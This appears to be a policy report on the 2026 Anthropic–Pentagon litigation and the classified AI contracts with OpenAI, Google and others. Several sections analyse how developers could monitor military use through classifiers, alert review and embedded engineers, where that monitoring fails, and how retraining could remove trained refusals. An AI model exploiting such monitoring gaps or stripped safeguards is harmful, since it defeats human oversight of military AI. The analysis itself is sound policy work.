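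There is strong evidence that Anthropic could not switch off or alter a deployed Claude from outside. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access. The government ran the networks and was well placed to prove that Anthropic had such access, but by then it had backed away from that claim and was arguing instead that it couldn't trust the company.

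The evidence that Anthropic knew nothing about the use of Claude is weaker. The statement denies only "direct visibility", so the company could have learned of it indirectly from sources such as Palantir, Amazon, government officials or its own cleared staff. Contract papers that Biddle obtained from the Pentagon also allow Anthropic and three other developers to receive briefings on military missions and threats, so that they can build more useful models. Anthropic evidently learned enough about the January operation to raise concerns, although it isn't clear how.

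Reports from the war with Iran show how little Anthropic could know about the military's use of its tools. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know, according to Biddle.

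Amodei's answer is consistent with the sworn statements but doesn't prove them. Someone at Anthropic with a clearance might have known about a classified use but been unable to tell him, and he couldn't have confirmed one in an interview. His answer also doesn't establish that the military used Claude in the strike.

The reported targeting may also have complied with Anthropic's terms. The military said that people made the final decisions when it used AI in Iran, and the terms forbade autonomous warfare but not target suggestions that a person reviews. To judge compliance, Anthropic would need to know whether an officer examined each target or approved a long list in a few minutes. Claude's logs might not show this, because the review happens after Claude responds.

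### The rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. One case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco and the other to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
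| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

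Lin called the government's record "slim". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The law in her case targets adversaries that might sabotage a military system, and Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models counted heavily against the accusation that it might do so.

The three judges in Washington were more cautious from the start. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation,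 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Their ruling in September depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hidden and hostile acts, like those Congress feared from the Russian software company Kaspersky. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, took the word to cover any deliberate control over how a product functions. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even though it does so openly. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive.

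This reasoning makes remote access largely irrelevant. Anthropic had shown that it could not interfere with a deployed model, but it lost because of what it could do before deployment. For example, a refusal trained into Claude before delivery will still operate on a sealed network years later.

The government's pre-deployment tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. Testers can check whether Claude refuses to summarise an intercepted message, but they can't try every request that might come up in a war. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The word "deems" matters because the two sides might interpret the same contract differently, and a trained refusal would enforce Anthropic's interpretation.

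Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic makes the related objection that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The objection has some force, because a company that builds a speed limiter into a military truck also controls how its product works, and could fall under the same definition even if it told the buyer about the limiter.

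The other main dispute was over procedure. The law normally requires officials to recommend a designation, and the government must then give the company its reasons and 30 days to reply. Hegseth announced his decision four days before he received the recommendation, and Anthropic didn't receive the reasons until 19 March. He relied on an exception for urgent threats, although he wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. The majority treated any shortcomings as harmless because a reply from Anthropic wouldn't have changed his mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes the rehearing petition. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth could have ended its contracts instead, since the law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

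The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and defence contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the petition by early December 2026.

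### Moving the Pentagon off Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than some had expected. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* cites a February estimate from Defense One that the switch would take three months or more. Operators would have to change the data they fed into the models, check that the replacements worked as expected, and find new ways to share data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

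On 10 September, eight days after the department's deadline, Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent reported that users of Palantir's Maven, a system for military intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier, and that Michael expected the remaining work to move by the end of the month. The department doesn't appear to have confirmed since that it finished.

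Michael, who had good reason to present the change as a success, said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, but the official was mainly complaining about GenAI.mil, which didn't let them build agents or connect the model to email.

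Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers, including OpenAI, which says its contract has similar limits.

### Enforcing a restriction without seeing the use

Anthropic fought to keep two restrictions that, by its own account, it could not enforce on the networks where they mattered most. The restrictions still had some value, because military lawyers read contracts, and a written prohibition gives an officer grounds to object to an order or a reason to ask permission before trying something new. But this depends on the customer's good faith, so a developer also needs ways to deal with a customer who ignores the contract.

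A trained refusal is the only one of these that works inside an air gap without anyone's help. It works best against a user who openly asks for something forbidden. Suppose a drone sends Claude a photograph with a prompt to identify whether the vehicle in it is a tank. The request looks the same whether an officer will read the answer or a program will use it to decide whether to fire. Refusing all such requests would make Claude useless for ordinary intelligence work, but if Claude answers them, it may become part of an autonomous weapon.

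Anthropic could train Claude to ask whether a person will review the answer, but Claude would have to trust the reply. Anyone able to retrain the weights might also remove the refusal. Since the September ruling, a developer that trains refusals into a military model without first getting the Pentagon's agreement could be designated a supply-chain risk, unless the full court reverses the ruling.

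An intermediary could also report a breach to Anthropic. Palantir can see how customers have connected Claude to other software, and could notice a program acting on Claude's answers without human review. But Palantir depends heavily on the Pentagon's business, and may not be allowed to tell Anthropic about a classified operation. No public contract requires it to report such a breach. Anthropic's cleared employees could receive a report, but like OpenAI's researchers at Los Alamos, they couldn't take classified evidence back to their company.

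A government inspector could check for forbidden use better, because an inspector can be given access to the logs and the people involved. Anthropic might then get a yearly statement that the inspector had found none. Anthropic would have to trust the inspector, but the statement would reveal nothing about particular operations.

If a breach comes to light, Anthropic can end the contract, refuse to supply new versions or sue. None of these steps stops the copy already on the network, and in 2026 the Pentagon moved off Claude on its own timetable. Withholding updates does hurt the customer more over time because, as Michael put it, the leading model changes every month. But Anthropic had most of this leverage when the Pentagon relied on Claude alone. With several suppliers on the same networks, the department can replace any one of them much faster, so a developer that withdraws its model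 over a breach may only hand the work to a competitor.

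## OpenAI and other vendors: the Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified networks

OpenAI reached terms with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published extracts from the contract the next day and added to them on 2 March. According to OpenAI, the agreement protects the two limits Anthropic had refused to give up and a third, and lets OpenAI check that the military respects them. Anthropic has told the courts that it had no such ability. The public has seen only parts of OpenAI's contract, and even less of the later agreements with Google and other companies.

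### What the contract forbids

When OpenAI announced its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The February contract instead allows "all lawful purposes", with some exceptions. OpenAI presented the exceptions as three "red lines", but the contract's wording is narrower.

| Red line | What the published contract text forbids |
|---|---|
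| Mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information (February); intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (March) |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval |

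The limits on weapons and automated decisions apply only where another rule already requires human involvement. For weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, a 2023 policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in a July letter to Hegseth from Warren, a Democratic senator; Warren 2026). A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an officer who decides to launch a weapon has exercised judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own target. On that reading, no policy requires "human control" of the attack, so the contract doesn't forbid the attack. OpenAI could reply that the human judgement the directive requires is a form of human control.

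The department's directive already requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment. The contract repeats this requirement, which gives OpenAI grounds to complain if the department skips the tests.

### The March amendment

OpenAI's February text on surveillance did not rule out the lawful purchase of Americans' data from brokers, which had worried Anthropic. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised the same problem in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told a user on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to get or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* gave evidence that she was wrong, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location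 data without a warrant.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the contract. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly covers "commercially acquired" information. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that the original named only "private information", which would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data open to use. Axios' sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed the change. The latest OpenAI contract document that Biddle describes dates from 27 February, so it can't show whether they signed later.

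Critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst uses purchased phone records to track a foreign arms dealer, and the records also show where 5,000 Americans slept last month. The analyst wasn't looking for the Americans, and the government regards such incidental collection as legal. If the analyst then asks the model where one of those Americans goes on Sundays, the monitoring has probably become deliberate, but establishing this requires knowing why the analyst asked.

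Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance" at all. (Anthropic partly funds the political group that Carson co-founded.)

OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published on 2 March contains this promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a genuine restriction of this kind would be in the contract.

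The promise also covers agencies rather than intelligence work in general. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the journalist Poulson reported that when OpenAI announced the exclusion, it had an active $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command. Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract doesn't contradict the promise. But Cyber Command works closely with the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both at once.

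### Whether the contract freezes today's law

A contract that allows all lawful uses will allow more if the law becomes looser. OpenAI says its contract prevents this because it refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the military must keep to those standards even if the rules change.

The published text supports this claim only in the sentence about testing, which cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. The other references have no such date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. The contract also refers to "applicable" laws and directives, which a court would ordinarily take to mean those in force at the time of use.

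Suppose that in 2027 the Pentagon replaces the directive with one that requires less testing and lets drones attack unmanned vehicles without human involvement. OpenAI could insist on the 2023 tests because the contract names that version. It would have a weaker case against the unsupervised attacks, because the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which could mean the new policy. OpenAI could argue that the two sentences should be read together, so the date covers both.

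A sentence elsewhere in OpenAI's contract could settle the matter by tying every reference to the version in force on the day of signing. The contract may include one, but the extracts do not. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive.

Freezing the law would also preserve its gaps, including the one on purchased data that OpenAI needed the March amendment to cover.

### What OpenAI could detect

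OpenAI's case relies mostly on giving the Pentagon access to the model only through the cloud and keeping it off "edge devices", such as computers in drones and vehicles. Every request therefore goes through a data centre, where software can record and check it.

OpenAI says cloud deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. This argument is strong when the weapon is a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link. It is weaker when a program at a headquarters sends photographs to the cloud model, asks it to choose a target, and forwards the coordinates to a missile battery without an officer's review. OpenAI might detect such a program from a stream of identical requests arriving faster than a person could type them. But an intelligence office sorting photographs for its analysts could produce the same pattern, so OpenAI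 would have to find out how the answers were used.

The safety stack includes classifiers, programs meant to detect forbidden use by scoring requests and answers for signs of it. OpenAI says it will run and update them itself, and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Fortune wrote that OpenAI "plans to build" these systems, so at least some apparently didn't exist when the company signed.

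Running classifiers on a classified network requires access that other developers have lacked. Anthropic's staff could not consult the monitoring systems alongside Claude, and Microsoft had promised customers of its Top Secret cloud that OpenAI couldn't see their prompts. OpenAI does not say in its post which company's cloud the Pentagon would use. If it is Microsoft's, either the two companies and the Pentagon agreed on an exception to that promise, or OpenAI's software checks the prompts without OpenAI's employees seeing them.

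Updates raise a similar problem. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safety stack, which presumably lets it decide what a new classifier detects. But the government normally inspects software before allowing it into the network. If officials can postpone the installation, OpenAI can't be sure of promptly blocking a newly discovered way around its safeguards.

People also have to review the alerts. Suppose the service handles 200,000 requests a day, of which 20 cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest produces 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 85 hours a day, which is full-time work for eleven cleared people. These numbers are invented, but forbidden requests are probably rare enough for false alarms to outnumber real ones. OpenAI could raise the classifier's threshold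 and miss more violations, or let the department's staff review the alerts and rely on their reports.

OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Biddle found that the amendment of 27 February allows the engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer near a targeting team might notice officers approving a hundred targets in ten minutes, which a classifier couldn't detect from the prompts.

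But these engineers are there to help the military use the model, and someone whose job depends on good relations with a unit may be slow to report that unit. They also can't monitor all of a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. OpenAI hasn't explained what "in the loop" involves, including whether its researchers can read conversations or stop a use they object to. As at Los Alamos, secrecy rules would limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances.

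OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if it finds a breach. It would first need evidence that its managers are allowed to see, and the department might argue that the use was lawful. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. The published terms don't specify whether OpenAI could switch the service off on the day it gave notice, or whether the department could keep using the model while it looked for a replacement.

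Losing the money probably wouldn't deter OpenAI from ending the contract. The Pentagon announced the original agreement at $200 million, but HigherGov, which tracks procurement records, lists its potential value as $1,999,999, after a one-dollar increase, and its end date as June 2027. The record may not cover the classified work. OpenAI would have more reason to fear being excluded from all Pentagon business, as Anthropic was.

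### The contract papers released to The Intercept

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI office announced the four awards in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The awards funded prototypes, some of which later became the basis of tools on classified networks.

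The papers describe a closer relationship than the sale of a product. The companies advise the department on its AI strategy, train its staff, join simulated crises (tabletop exercises), and predict the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. Her objection is fair, but the developers also know things about unreleased models that an outside assessor would have to learn from them, so the department could use both kinds of assessment.

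The government redacted all of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment, the part of the papers most relevant to checking how the military uses the model. The heading could refer to the rights OpenAI has described in public, such as running classifiers and reading alerts. It could equally refer to the government's own oversight of the system, with no role for OpenAI.

Biddle found no such section in the papers about Google and xAI. Their classified contracts may have one, but the government had so far released documents on classified deployment only for OpenAI.

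### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, labelled as update P00003 to the 2025 agreement, committed OpenAI to delivering "Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes how accounts of the document's status changed.

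The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had both signed another document on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to a version called P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the text with the refusal clause was the signed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI, and within hours of the confirmation the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it. Days later, the lawyer said that the text was not final and that the government would provide the "correct document" later.

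OpenAI says the text was an early draft from the department, and that the department agreed to remove the clause after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's statement that it "never agreed" to such language is the stronger denial, because the spokesman's statement would be true even if a since-replaced version had contained the phrase.

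Both sides' evidence could be genuine if the department kept the label P00003 while the wording changed. The signatures of 6 February would then belong to a different text. The correct document would show whether this happened, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but everything beneath it is redacted.

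Even a rejected draft would show what the Pentagon wanted. A model with a low refusal rate can still have safeguards. OpenAI could train a model to answer more military questions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, while OpenAI's classifiers watched for forbidden ones. But the model would then stop fewer violations, and OpenAI would depend more on the classifiers' alerts and the people reading them. OpenAI says it doesn't give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

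OpenAI had been stricter on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. In February it agreed to allow all lawful uses there but supplied ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had already accepted the same terms and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

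### Google's classified terms

Google signed its agreement for classified work in late April 2026. The agreement's details are classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes, so most of what is known comes from a report in The Information. That report relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source separately confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

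| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance and weapons | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | "Should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety settings | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
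| Power over a disputed use | OpenAI says it can terminate for a breach | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |
| Basis | Extracts published by OpenAI | Press reports of a classified contract |

The difference over safety settings matters most for enforcement. If a Google filter blocks an analyst's request, the government can ask Google to relax it. The government could also complain to OpenAI about a blocked request, but according to OpenAI, the company would decide. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) presents the two contracts this way. The comparison relies on OpenAI's description of its own contract and a leak about Google's, and the full texts may be more similar than they appear.

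Google's wording on surveillance and weapons is also weak. *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the clause, under which the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a recommendation, whereas "shall not" would impose a duty. The oversight condition also appears to cover surveillance, so the clause might allow mass surveillance of Americans if there is appropriate human oversight. The clause does name target selection, which OpenAI's published text doesn't.

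Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that over 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive.

The missing veto may matter less than it seems, because it concerns only lawful decisions. OpenAI hasn't claimed a veto over individual military decisions either. Under both contracts, the department will usually judge whether a use is lawful, and the company may never hear about it.

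### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (Altoona Mirror, *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals*, 2026). Oracle soon became the eighth. All eight are to provide AI for Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

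The eight companies do different work. OpenAI develops models, and so does SpaceX since it merged with xAI. Oracle mainly supplies clouds and has ten regions, some of them Top Secret, for the US government and its customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer both clouds and models. NVIDIA is best known for chips but also publishes models. Reflection had not yet publicly released any model, which led Warren to ask why the department had chosen it. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements cover.

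A single set of terms would therefore fit these vendors poorly. A right to update classifiers matters to OpenAI but would be of little use to Oracle if Oracle only hosts other companies' models. In February, OpenAI had asked the government to offer its terms to every AI company. Google's reported terms are looser, so either the government didn't offer Google the OpenAI terms or Google didn't insist on them.

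Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how the agreements differed from the one xAI made that month. According to her letter, all the department had told Congress about the contracts was that they allow "lawful operational use". The department has been able to do without Claude by using other vendors' models. Eight months after the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a spokesperson said it had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

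### Procurement clauses

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026) that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations. She doubts that contracts are suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One reason is that each company in these agreements negotiates its own limits in secret, whereas a law is public and applies to every vendor.

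The government has also tried to standardise its AI contracts in a way that limits the restrictions vendors can set. In January, Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order and the Pentagon released an AI strategy that included powers to remove barriers to adoption (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole federal government, proposed its own clause on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the government's dispute with Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to include the clause in contracts for AI capabilities.

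The draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It would also have overridden the contractor's own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). If the contractor's usage policy banned tracking protesters but the law allowed it, an agency could have tracked them without breaking the contract.

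After objections from industry, GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. It dropped the sweeping licence and requires the government to give the contractor written notice and time to correct a problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revision applies only where a language model processes government data under a GSA contract, but the duties on those contractors are more detailed. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, complained in August that the clause still departs from ordinary commercial practice. GSA had not finalised it by October.

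The clause would probably have little direct effect on the classified agreements. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were "other transactions", contracts outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson notes that such deals don't appear on USASpending.gov, the main public record of federal spending. The clause could still apply if a defence agency bought AI through GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. It would matter more to civilian agencies, which can still buy Claude. GSA and Anthropic announced a discount for them on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

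### Protecting the weights

None of the published or reported terms requires anyone to protect the model weights. OpenAI's extracts don't cover who stores them, who may copy them, what happens if someone steals them, or how the government must delete them. The reports on Google's contract don't cover these points either. Such terms may be in OpenAI's separate contracts with whichever company runs the cloud, or in the redacted pages, since the government withheld some passages to protect companies' confidential information.

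Some of the terms protect the weights indirectly. OpenAI keeps its model off edge devices, which avoids putting copies in drones and vehicles that an enemy could capture. Google has said it provides "API access" to its commercial models, meaning the customer's programs send requests and receive answers without getting the model's weights. This arrangement would fit a Google-run cloud or the sealed machines of Google Distributed Cloud, but Google hasn't said which it uses for this agreement.

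GSA's clause safeguards the government's data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists contractors' duties on data protection, intellectual property and AI development. The revision lets vendors keep trade secrets, which might include a model's architecture, out of the documentation they must hand over. That helps prevent leaks through the documentation, but the revision doesn't require an agency that hosts a model to guard the weights.

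Ownership could become a problem when an agency pays to customise a model. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* warned in October that GSA's proposal could give the government ownership of modifications and other "Custom Development", without corresponding rights for the vendor. If this covers fine-tuned weights, the government might own a file that contains most of the developer's original model. A developer would want a contract that separates the modifications from the original model, perhaps by giving the government ownership of only the adapter.

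The number of copies on the Pentagon's classified networks is also unknown. If an air gap separates Level 6 from Level 7, a developer that serves both has to put at least one copy of its model on each, and the department may want spares in case a data centre fails. OpenAI's agreement runs until June 2027, according to the procurement record, and the company has not said what happens to its copies afterwards.
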